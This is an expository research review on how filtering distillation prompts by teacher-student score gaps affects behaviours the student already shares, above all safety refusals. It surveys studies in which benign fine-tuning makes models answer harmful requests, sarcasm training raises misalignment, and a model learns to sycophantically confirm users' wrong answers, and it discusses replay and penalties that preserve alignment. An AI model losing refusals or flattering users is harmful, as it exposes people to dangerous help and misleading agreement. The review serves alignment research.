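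This is compatible with the *DeltaPrompts* experiment on charts and documents, where training on any 500 questions helped a little, but adding more questions that the teacher and student answered the same way barely helped. Prompts without a gap can teach the student something, but a few may be enough.

The same could be true of values. If a student refuses harmful requests curtly and its teacher explains its refusals and suggests safer alternatives, a judge that checks only for refusal would give both full marks. Distillation on those prompts could still pass on the teacher's manner, but the filter would exclude them. Training can also affect behavior beyond the training prompts. Training on one hard mathematics problem raised students' average score from 32.4% to 40.5% on a coding test and from 19.4% to 24.2% on science questions. Those side effects were improvements, but the side effects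 of training on flattery might not be good for refusals.

Difficulty had the opposite effect in preference training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that different training runs tend to learn preference pairs in the same order, so some pairs are consistently harder than others. Training on the hardest pairs lowered performance for four language models on two datasets. Removing them before direct preference optimization raised win rates by 9–16% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers to general instructions. The win rate measures how often this judge prefers a model's answers, so it could rise without the model becoming any more honest.

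The two studies mean different things by difficulty. For Hou and colleagues, a problem is hard when both models get it wrong, but the teacher can still guide individual steps. Preference training lacks this guidance because it only compares whole answers. Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest preference pairs exceed what the model can learn, and that more capable models can handle harder ones. Some of the hardest pairs may also have the wrong answer marked as better, as the hardest images in pruning experiments often had wrong labels.

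The length of the answers and the choice of teacher may matter too. In the main experiment by Hou and colleagues, the teacher was the same size as the student and reasoned similarly, so the student could probably learn many of its corrections. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had only been pretrained, training on eight hard problems raised accuracy from 6.3% to 21.3%, still close to the 22.5% from the full set.

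A gap filter's effect therefore depends on the training that follows it. The filter may discard useful prompts on which both models fail if it is used before on-policy distillation, but it may help before preference training by removing pairs whose answers are too close in quality for the student to tell apart. A large gap in scores probably makes a pair easier to learn, though neither study tested this.

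### Dropping prompts that give no gradient

Reinforcement learning has a similar filter with a stronger justification. In GRPO, a common method for tasks with checkable answers, the model attempts each prompt several times and a program gives each attempt a reward R. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, where

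advantage = (R − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of those rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no gradient. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops such prompts and draws others until the batch is full.

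Dropping prompts that the model always solves or always fails loses nothing at that step in DAPO, because they wouldn't have changed the model. This doesn't hold for distillation, where such prompts can still produce a gradient, as the eight-problem experiments show. Even in DAPO, refilling the batch gives the remaining prompts more influence on each update.

DAPO compares the student's attempts with each other and uses no teacher. If the student fails all eight attempts and the teacher succeeds, DAPO drops the prompt but a gap filter keeps it. If the student succeeds six times and the teacher four, DAPO keeps the prompt but a gap filter drops it.

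DAPO also checks a prompt again each time it comes up. If a student refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of a mixed result, so DAPO usually drops the prompt. If training on other prompts lowers the refusal rate to 90%, the chance rises to 57%, and the prompt starts contributing to training again. A gap filter that runs once before training can't bring back a prompt it has dropped. But if the student stops refusing altogether, DAPO can't help either, because all eight attempts fail and it drops the prompt.

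*DiffGate* adds a teacher's token-by-token guidance to GRPO, but only on failed attempts, and makes the guidance stronger when more of the attempts at a prompt have failed. Early in training, the students failed all 16 attempts on 14–36% of prompts, and GRPO alone could teach them nothing from those prompts. Compared with GRPO alone, *DiffGate* raised average accuracy on code by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 1.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, average accuracy fell by 0.5 and 0.3 points, but the chance that at least one of eight answers was right rose by 1.1 and 3.9 points. Applying the guidance equally to all failed attempts, however hard the prompt, lowered average accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

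### How much of the gap is noise

Two equally good models rarely get the same score, because both their answers and the judge's marks vary. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the gap then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. With a threshold of 1, the filter keeps a prompt when this noise exceeds 1/1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations, which happens about 24% of the time. Although the real gap on those prompts is zero, the average measured gap is 1.83 points.

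If the developer averages the scores of four answers from each model, the noise in the gap halves. The filter then keeps about 8% of the prompts, with an average apparent gap of 1.32. Averaging also helps the filter find real gaps:

| Real gap | Kept with 1 answer per model | With 4 | With 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 76% | 92% |

Noise can greatly change the training mix. In the invented pool of 10,000 prompts, the student did worse than the teacher on 120 of the 6,000 refusal prompts. If the models are equally good on the other 5,880 and the filter catches every real gap, noise lets through about 1,410 more refusal prompts when each model gives one answer. If the judge is equally noisy about flattery and admitting mistakes, refusal prompts then make up about 41% of the training set, compared with 7% for a perfect judge. With four answers per model,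 they make up about 25%. A more accurate judge would remove more of this accidental anchor data, so adding anchor data deliberately would be safer.

Whether the accidental prompts help also depends on the source of the noise. On average, half of the apparent gap of 1.83 comes from an unusually high score for the teacher and half from an unusually low score for the student. If the scores vary because the answers vary, the teacher's answer is about 0.9 points better than usual, and the student can safely learn from it. If they vary because the judge makes mistakes, the teacher's answer is no better than usual and may contain a flaw that the judge missed.

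Averaging scores over more answers doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias. If a judge favours the teacher's style by 1.5 points, the filter can't distinguish that from a real gap of 1.5, and using more answers makes the filter keep more of the affected prompts. Jiang and colleagues removed the bias from answer order by scoring the answers in both orders, but that wouldn't correct a preference for longer answers.

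With pass-or-fail scores, by contrast, the filter selects few problems by chance when both models nearly always succeed. Suppose that the teacher and student each make eight attempts at a problem and the filter keeps it if the teacher succeeds more often, as in Agentic-OPD. If both models succeed half the time, the filter keeps the problem about 40% of the time by chance. If both succeed 99% of the time, it keeps the problem only about 7% of the time. As long as the judge marks each attempt correctly, even a problem kept by chance is one the student failed at least once. For a behaviour such as refusal, the filter would therefore limit training to prompts on which the student had actually lapsed.

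## What happens to behaviours the student already shares

Nobody seems to have directly measured how a gap filter affects behaviours the student already shares with its teacher. Results from related experiments range from an almost complete loss of refusals to better refusals on subjects the training data left out.

### A prompt with nothing to teach yet

A prompt that gives no gradient at the first training step can still matter at later ones, even for a student with only two parameters.

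Suppose the two numbers, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), both start at zero. Behaviour A is correct when a·θ = 0 and behaviour B is correct when b·θ = 1, where a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). A therefore depends only on θ₁, while B depends on 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. The student starts with A right and B wrong, so a gap filter keeps only B. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are

gradient for A = (a·θ) a,

gradient for B = (b·θ − 1) b.

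At the start, the first is zero and the second is −b. Training on B alone moves θ along b until B's output is correct, at θ = (0.6, 0.8). A's output is then 0.6, but it should be 0.

Training on both behaviours begins with the same step as training on B alone, which takes θ to, say, (0.06, 0.08). A's gradient is now (0.06, 0), which pushes θ₁ back towards zero. The student has to get B right through θ₂, which A doesn't use, and it ends at (0, 1.25) with no error on either behaviour.

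This student could have kept both behaviours, unlike the earlier one with a single cut-off. But gradient descent on B alone takes the shortest path to a correct B, which changes θ₁. Spare capacity is therefore not enough to protect a behaviour that the filter has dropped.

The damage depends on the angle between a and b, which is about 53° here. If b were (0, 1), at right angles to a, training on B would end at (0, 1) and leave A untouched. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the general case for linear models that learn one task after another, assuming that some solution θ* gets every task right. For two behaviours like A and B, at an angle φ, the error on the first after training on the second is at most

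‖θ*‖ cos φ sin φ,

where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the solution. In the example, that is 1.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6.

For a solution of a given length, this limit is highest at 45° and falls to zero at 0° and 90°. Nearly identical behaviours survive because learning one largely teaches the other, and unrelated behaviours survive because they depend on different things. Behaviours that partly overlap are at risk. So are those where near-identical inputs call for opposite responses, because only a very long θ* can satisfy both. If a and b were 10° apart and had to give 0 and 1, A would be off by 0.98. Refusing to explain how to make a poison and agreeing to explain how to store one might be such a pair.

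Evron and colleagues also show that a linear model forgets nothing if the new examples cover every direction that the old ones depend on. By that reasoning, if the refusal prompts that the filter keeps in the invented pool are varied enough, training on them could also preserve the student's refusals on the prompts that the filter drops.

### Right angles may not last

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on an unrelated subject can affect refusals because the direction of training changes along the way. Without that change, we would expect refusals to be left alone, since two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to right angles.

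The two-parameter example shows this effect if A depends on θ₁ as before but B's output is θ₂(1 + θ₁), with a target of 1. B's gradient at the start is (0, −1), at right angles to a, so the first step changes only θ₂. Once θ₂ is above zero, raising θ₁ also raises B's output, so training on B starts to increase θ₁. With small steps, the student ends near (0.27, 0.79), where A is off by 0.27, although (0, 1) would have got both right.

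Springer and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the student starts out optimal on the behaviour in question, that this behaviour is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends training towards those directions. Early in training, the student's drift in those directions then grows with the square of training time, and the loss on the behaviour grows with the fourth power, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by about 16. If that holds for real models, finding refusals intact after a few steps is weak evidence that they will be intact at the end.

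Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory in their experiments. They fine-tuned two small models on various datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. After training on 100 school mathematics problems, the rating of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 it reached after training on openly harmful examples. The rating of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. Springer and colleagues conclude that some degradation is unavoidable, but two of their Llama runs left the rating at 1.10. Both used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

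### How refusals disappear

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety*. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites it among several studies in which standard instruction data with no harmful content weakened a model's safety training. Such data are hard to screen out because toxicity filters don't flag them.

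Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how quickly this can happen. They took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, and gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, and counted unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests:

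| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
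| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The versions with extra safety training gave no unsafe answers at the start. If a judge had scored them only on safety, a gap filter would have dropped all of these requests, since no teacher could do better. But after full-weight training on 100 harmless examples, they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests, so a perfect score before training does not guarantee that a behaviour will last. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the one with none.

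Other abilities suffered less. On a general knowledge test, the ordinary Llama model's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples, and the Qwen model's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's loss of almost 14 points suggests the training was rather rough, but Qwen's refusals collapsed with much less damage elsewhere.

Guo and colleagues also trained the three Llama versions on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients looked least likely to weaken safety. They measured this risk in two ways. With examples chosen by the first measure, the models gave unsafe answers 53–55% of the time, compared with 63–83% for random examples. With the second, the rate was 62–71%, and one version did worse than with random examples. A developer probably can't protect refusals just by choosing carefully which other prompts to keep.

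The refusals hadn't gone completely, however. After training on 100 harmless examples, just ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. For the Llama model with the most safety training, starting its answers with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations at the start of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing words over compliant ones. They conclude that the model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but that the last layers no longer turn this into a refusal.

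That is good news for refusals in the invented pool, where far more than ten refusal prompts survive the filter.

### Traits that move together

Refusals could be a special case, because so much depends on the first few words. *Side Effects of Character Training* looked at a wider range of dispositions. It used 11 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on a different constitution, a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing a trait such as humour, remorse or sycophancy. In the first stage of training, a teacher with the constitution in its prompt writes the preferred answers and the unmodified student writes the rejected ones. The student then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization. Preference training after a gap filter would use the same kind of pairs, except that a judge would have checked that the teacher's answer was better.

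The models then answered moral dilemmas and judged one another's answers against all 11 constitutions. On the scoring scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference. Training on a trait raised the score for that trait by 156 points on average, so the training mostly worked. But training on any of the ten other traits lowered the score for "goodness", even when the trait was "loving", and training on goodness itself raised it by only 15 points.

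The Qwen model probably got worse on goodness because it had already been trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. It was near its best, so almost any change made it worse. Behaviour A in the two-parameter example was in the same position. This result suggests that behaviours a gap filter treats as safe may still get worse during training.

Some side effects were hard to predict. The model trained on sarcasm scored 140 points above the original on "misalignment", more than the 115-point gain of the model trained on misalignment itself. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the sarcasm constitution was only in the model's prompt. The judges saw the prompted model's sarcasm as an obvious performance, whereas the trained model's answers were malicious in a quieter way that matched the misalignment criteria.

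These results are about values, at least as other models judge them, and such results are rarer than they should be. However, they come from a single base model, and a model with misalignment training may be an unreliable judge.

### How far the student moves, and whose answers it learns from

With LoRA, the models in Guo and colleagues' experiment kept most of their refusals after 100 examples but lost more after 5,000. One reason may be that LoRA limits how far the weights can move, but the movement still adds up over a long run.

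Researchers have also measured how far training moves a model by looking at what it writes. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task, and not on the training algorithm. Lambert reports that this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship across its models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor substitute for testing the behaviour itself.

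Both studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own answers, which tends to keep it close to where it started. *Retaining by Doing* also found less forgetting when supervised fine-tuning used answers produced by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. After a gap filter, on-policy distillation should therefore disrupt shared behaviours less than supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, although neither study tested a gap filter.

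Training on another model's writing can also weaken a student's abilities in areas unrelated to the training prompts. Some students get worse at long mathematics problems after training on another model's everyday chat answers, even when that model is better at mathematics. Their scores on multiple-choice questions hardly change. The student seems to pick up an unfamiliar way of reasoning that it uses badly. A little training on its own earlier answers usually restores most of the ability, much as ten safety examples restored the refusals.

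### Opinions that preference training left alone

Shared values don't always erode. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training. They asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities. This is a narrower idea of a value than honesty under pressure, but the models had to express it in their own words.

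Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions early and sometimes substantially. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of support by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration.

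Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training on two popular datasets and report little or no further drift. They used direct preference optimization, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and SimPO (a simplified method that makes no comparison with the starting model). On one of the two datasets, "little or no drift" fits the results on abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11, better than those on climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both climate change shifts are larger than the one Alpaca had caused on immigration.

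They think the shifts are small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style, length or tone. To test this, they built a dataset with a large value gap. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was preferred in one version of the dataset and rejected in the other.

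The results for the small Llama model on immigration depended on the algorithm:

- PPO changed the probability of support by at most 0.02 in either version, probably because it penalises movement away from the starting model.
- Direct preference optimization raised support by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive, which was already the model's leaning. When they were opposed, the model moved only part of the way towards them.
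- SimPO raised support by 0.15 when the preferred answers were supportive.

If the judge scores anything related to values, a gap filter could turn a dataset with a small value gap into one with a large gap, so the mostly reassuring results for common datasets might not apply. But the artificial dataset covered all 11 topics that Bhatia and colleagues tested, so its results show how strongly preference training can change opinions that the data address, not what happens to other opinions.

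### One disposition behind many behaviours

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested behaviours left out of the training data. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe responses to harmful prompts, which covered many kinds of harm in the broad versions and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow ones.

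Each narrow version also had a category that it never saw in training. Two other models checked the harassment prompts for anything about chemical or biological harm, and the illegal ones for misinformation. They found two such prompts among 700 in the first case and none in the second. Del Pinal and colleagues repeated the experiment with four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and deference to humans, so each result is a range:

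| Harmful requests in the test | Before | After broad training | After narrow training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological (narrow: harassment only) | 97.6% | 7.6–13.8% | 31.9–44.3% |
| Misinformation (narrow: illegal acts only) | 90.7% | 3.0–24.1% | 13.3–28.9% |

Training on harassment prevented more than half of the harmful answers about chemical and biological subjects, although broad training worked much better. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on this test, but each training set included 500 helpful answers, which makes blanket refusal less likely.

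One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly selects one. A character who won't help to bully a colleague probably won't help to make a nerve agent either. This would also explain the earlier finding that training a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other ways.

Besides learning to refuse, the models changed which ethical positions they agreed with. Before safety training, the Mistral model agreed with 61% of a set of utilitarian positions and 63% of a set of duty-based ones. After training on harassment prompts with responses that appealed to consequences, it agreed with 84% of the utilitarian positions and 32% of the duty-based ones. When the responses appealed to duties instead, the figures were 35% and 96%. No training prompt had asked about ethical theory, so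 the reasons given in the responses must have affected the model's answers about it.

This experiment is encouraging but indirect evidence for a gap filter. It shows that a model can gain safe behaviour in one area by learning it in another, whereas a gap filter's student already has the behaviours that the filter drops from training and needs to retain them. Still, if one disposition produces both those behaviours and the ones being trained, the training should support both.

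Training on the flattery prompts in the invented pool could strengthen or weaken the student's refusals. If the teacher's answers train the student to put a user's interests ahead of the user's approval, refusals might get stronger, because turning down a harmful request also means disappointing someone. But if the student mainly learns to skip the polite preamble and answer directly, it could lose the apologetic opening that many refusals depend on. Both sets of answers could earn the same score for not flattering the user.

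## Holding shared behaviours in place

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples restored refusals that training on a hundred harmless examples had largely removed. A developer who uses a gap filter can act before such damage occurs. The filter sets aside thousands of prompts that the student already handled well, along with both models' answers to them. The developer can put some of these prompts back into training, penalise the student for moving away from its starting point, train it on its own answers, or run the filter again during training.

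### Replaying agreed examples

Replay means mixing examples of old behaviour in with the new training data, and a small number is often enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, estimates that when about 5% of the training examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) mixed 2,483 safety examples into a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's training on school mathematics, and almost no harmful requests succeeded afterwards. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), fine-tuning without safety data led to a harmfulness score of 2.37. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered it to 1.48, and adding 150 examples chosen for clear refusals across many categories of harm lowered it to 1.19. Adding 250 examples chosen this way lowered it to 0.80.

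In the invented pool, the filter kept 1,700 prompts and dropped 8,300. Adding back just 189 of the dropped prompts would make anchor data a tenth of the training set.

More anchor data is not always better. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics with different amounts of safety data. When the safety data came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, the models became less safe as its share rose. A few examples from Aegis, another public dataset, made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe again.

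The source of the answers may explain some of this. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each student write its own safety prompts and answer them, then made these a tenth of its fine-tuning data. They compared this with the two public datasets on five tasks, and measured how often the students gave harmful answers:

| Student | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Student's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
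| OLMo 2 | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

For OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, the original safety examples gave 0.6%, about the same as the student's own answers. Most task scores barely changed, but Mistral's accuracy on a test of pronouns fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. A separate safety model flagged harmful answers from the students. Fang and colleagues replaced these with safe answers and oversampled them, so some of the benefit may come from the corrections.

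After a gap filter removes prompts on which the two models agree, the developer can replay those prompts with either model's answer. The teacher's answer may still teach the student something new, which can be unwanted when the aim is to keep a behaviour as it is.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran an experiment close to this choice. They trained a Mistral and a Llama model on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, and mixed the same 500 anchor examples into each stage's 5,000 task examples. The anchors were 350 harmful requests that the starting model already refused and 150 harmless ones that it already answered, much like the prompts a gap filter drops. One version of the student learned to reproduce answers from an outside dataset. Another only had to match the scores that the starting model gave to every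 possible next token in those answers. For Mistral, the average changes from the starting model were:

| Training on the anchors | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce the supplied answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Match the starting model | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Without either kind of training on the anchors, both models answered more harmful requests than they had at the start. Training on the supplied answers made Mistral far safer but far less useful, even though it had already handled all 500 prompts well. Training it to match the starting model kept its safety and usefulness roughly the same. A developer who is happy with the student's refusals would probably prefer matching the starting model, and one who isn't should look for a better teacher.

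Anchor data also has to cover the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the hardest half of a set of harmful prompts, after which it answered only 2.1% of the harmful requests in one test. But models trained only on harmful prompts, hard or random, refused 74–84% of harmless requests written to look like attacks. Adding an equal number of such harmless requests to the training data cut these refusals to 30–51%, but raised the share of harmful requests answered by the model trained on hard prompts to 5.1%. The invented pool has no prompts of this kind, so the developer would have to write some.

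### Penalising movement

Instead of replaying answers, a developer can add a penalty to the loss:

loss = average of ℓ(x) over the kept prompts + β × average of D(S₀‖S) over the anchor prompts.

Here ℓ(x) is the ordinary training loss on prompt x, S₀ gives the starting student's next-token probabilities, S gives those of the student in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty requires either keeping a copy of the starting student in memory or storing its probabilities.

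In reinforcement learning, developers usually compute a KL penalty (with S and S₀ swapped) on the same prompts they train on. After a gap filter, those would be the prompts the filter kept, so the penalty would protect the dropped ones only indirectly.

The two-parameter student makes the difference clear. Behaviour A needs θ₁ = 0, behaviour B needs 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ = 1, and training on B alone left A off by 0.6. For this student, half the squared change in output can stand in for the KL divergence. With β at 1, the two choices of prompt give these results:

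- With the penalty on B's prompts, the student stops at (0.3, 0.4). A is off by only 0.3, but B's output is 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty halved the damage by halving the learning.
- With the penalty on A's prompts, the student ends at (0, 1.25), and both behaviours are correct. Any β above zero gives the same result if training runs long enough.

*Retaining by Doing* tested the usual kind of penalty by running reinforcement learning with β at 0.05 and at zero. Forgetting was about the same either way, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. The study didn't test a penalty on anchor prompts, so this result doesn't count against one.

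Replaying the student's own answers is closely related to a penalty on anchor prompts. If the starting student wrote the answer y, then on average

−log S(y) = D(S₀‖S) + a constant,

so both methods push the student in the same direction. But replay uses only the tokens in the sampled answer, whereas the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If training passes over a few hundred answers many times, the student may memorise them without keeping the behaviour they represent.

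### When the anchor data is narrow

Nobody can collect anchor data for every situation. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested what a limited set can do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give harmful medical advice, which also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

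Mixing in those examples didn't help, and slightly lowered the share of acceptable answers to general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off, as did direct preference optimization on pairs of good and bad answers. The training data was deliberately harmful, so this was a harsher test than training on a good teacher's answers.

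In their second experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training prompts, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also started to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. The anchor data showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capitals. A KL penalty again looked promising, as did a method that removes from each update the part along the anchor data's gradient. But the results varied a lot across six training runs, and only anchor examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers to those problems.

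That last result matters for the gap filter because the behaviours closest to the new training may need the most anchor data. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy task, where a model learned to name a colour for each combination of a word and a point. They then retrained it with the colours reversed for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data mostly helped with that word alone, but adding five often helped with whole categories that were still missing from the data. Random strings of letters recovered most easily, while words about negative emotions, presumably the closest in meaning to the retrained words, recovered slowly.

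For a student learning not to flatter, the nearest behaviours might include agreeing with a user who is right and comforting one who is upset. A random sample of refusals to help make bombs would do little to preserve either behaviour.

### Training on the student's own answers

On-policy methods don't need anchor data. They try to limit how far the student moves while it learns the new behaviour.

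*RL's Razor* trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It then compared versions that had learned the new task equally well. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost more as the new skill improved. Lambert reports a 96% figure for how well KL divergence explains forgetting, but that comes from a small image classifier, and the figure for the language models was 71%.

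The image classifier experiment also tested the cause. The network had to identify whether a digit was odd or even, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity. When supervised training used the correct labels closest to what the network would already have answered, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A developer could apply the same idea after a gap filter by sampling several answers from the teacher and training on the good one to which the student assigns the highest probability.

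*Retaining by Doing* gives figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Supervised fine-tuning used a larger Llama model's answers, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. The losses are averages over other tests, and a negative loss is an improvement:

| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
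| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The other tests included two on safety, so refusals count towards these averages, though the averages don't show how refusals changed on their own.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is hard to define for many values. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use examples of good answers instead:

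1. Give the student a prompt and let it answer.
2. Give a second copy the same prompt along with a good example answer. This copy is the teacher.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities along the answer the student wrote.

The teacher stays close to the student because it is nearly the same model. On a tool-use task, showing the model the example raised its accuracy from 42% to 100%, yet the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. Students trained this way learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. The method took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat supervised fine-tuning by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model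 and by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model, but did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Later work is less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a similar method, SDPO, and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on programming. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with both methods on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, but the score had dropped to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Its tool use score fell from 48.9% at the start to 9.9% at the end. A version of SDPO whose teacher changed along with the student collapsed completely after the third subject. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

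Wang and colleagues think SDPO moves the student further than necessary. GRPO rewards any correct answer, including ones the student already tends to give, whereas a teacher given extra information pulls the student towards particular wording and reasoning on every token. A separate teacher model could pull even harder, so on-policy distillation after a gap filter does not guarantee that shared behaviours will survive.

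They also found that the worst losses were on subjects at a moderate distance from the training data, which fits the theory that partly overlapping behaviours are most at risk. Averaging the weights from before and after mathematics training recovered some of the loss. A logic score that had dropped from 81.6% to 74.5% rose to 76.4%, but the model lost some of its gain in mathematics. Averaging takes little enough compute to try after almost any fine-tuning run, but it hasn't been shown to restore a value.

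### Running the filter again

None of these methods checks whether a behaviour has survived. Running the filter again does, at least for prompts in the pool.

Suppose training on flattery lowers the student's refusal rate from 99% to 90% on the 5,880 refusal prompts that the filter dropped, while the teacher still refuses every time. With a pass-or-fail judge and one answer from each model, about 588 of these prompts would return to the training set, compared with about 59 without the decline. A few hundred examples should be plenty to strengthen refusals again, so the filter doesn't need to catch a lapse on every prompt.

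Small declines in quality are harder to catch. Suppose the student still refuses but no longer suggests safer alternatives, and its score falls from 9 to 8.2 on every prompt. With a one-point threshold and a perfectly accurate judge, no prompt returns to training. A noisy judge would do better by accident. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the share of prompts that pass the filter rises from 24% before the decline to 44% after it.

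The developer can detect a decline without relying on luck by averaging the gap over all the refusal prompts. With the same noise, the average over 5,880 prompts has a standard error of only 0.02, so even a decline of 0.1 would be clear. The threshold is still useful for choosing which prompts to train on, but it is a poor way to detect a decline.

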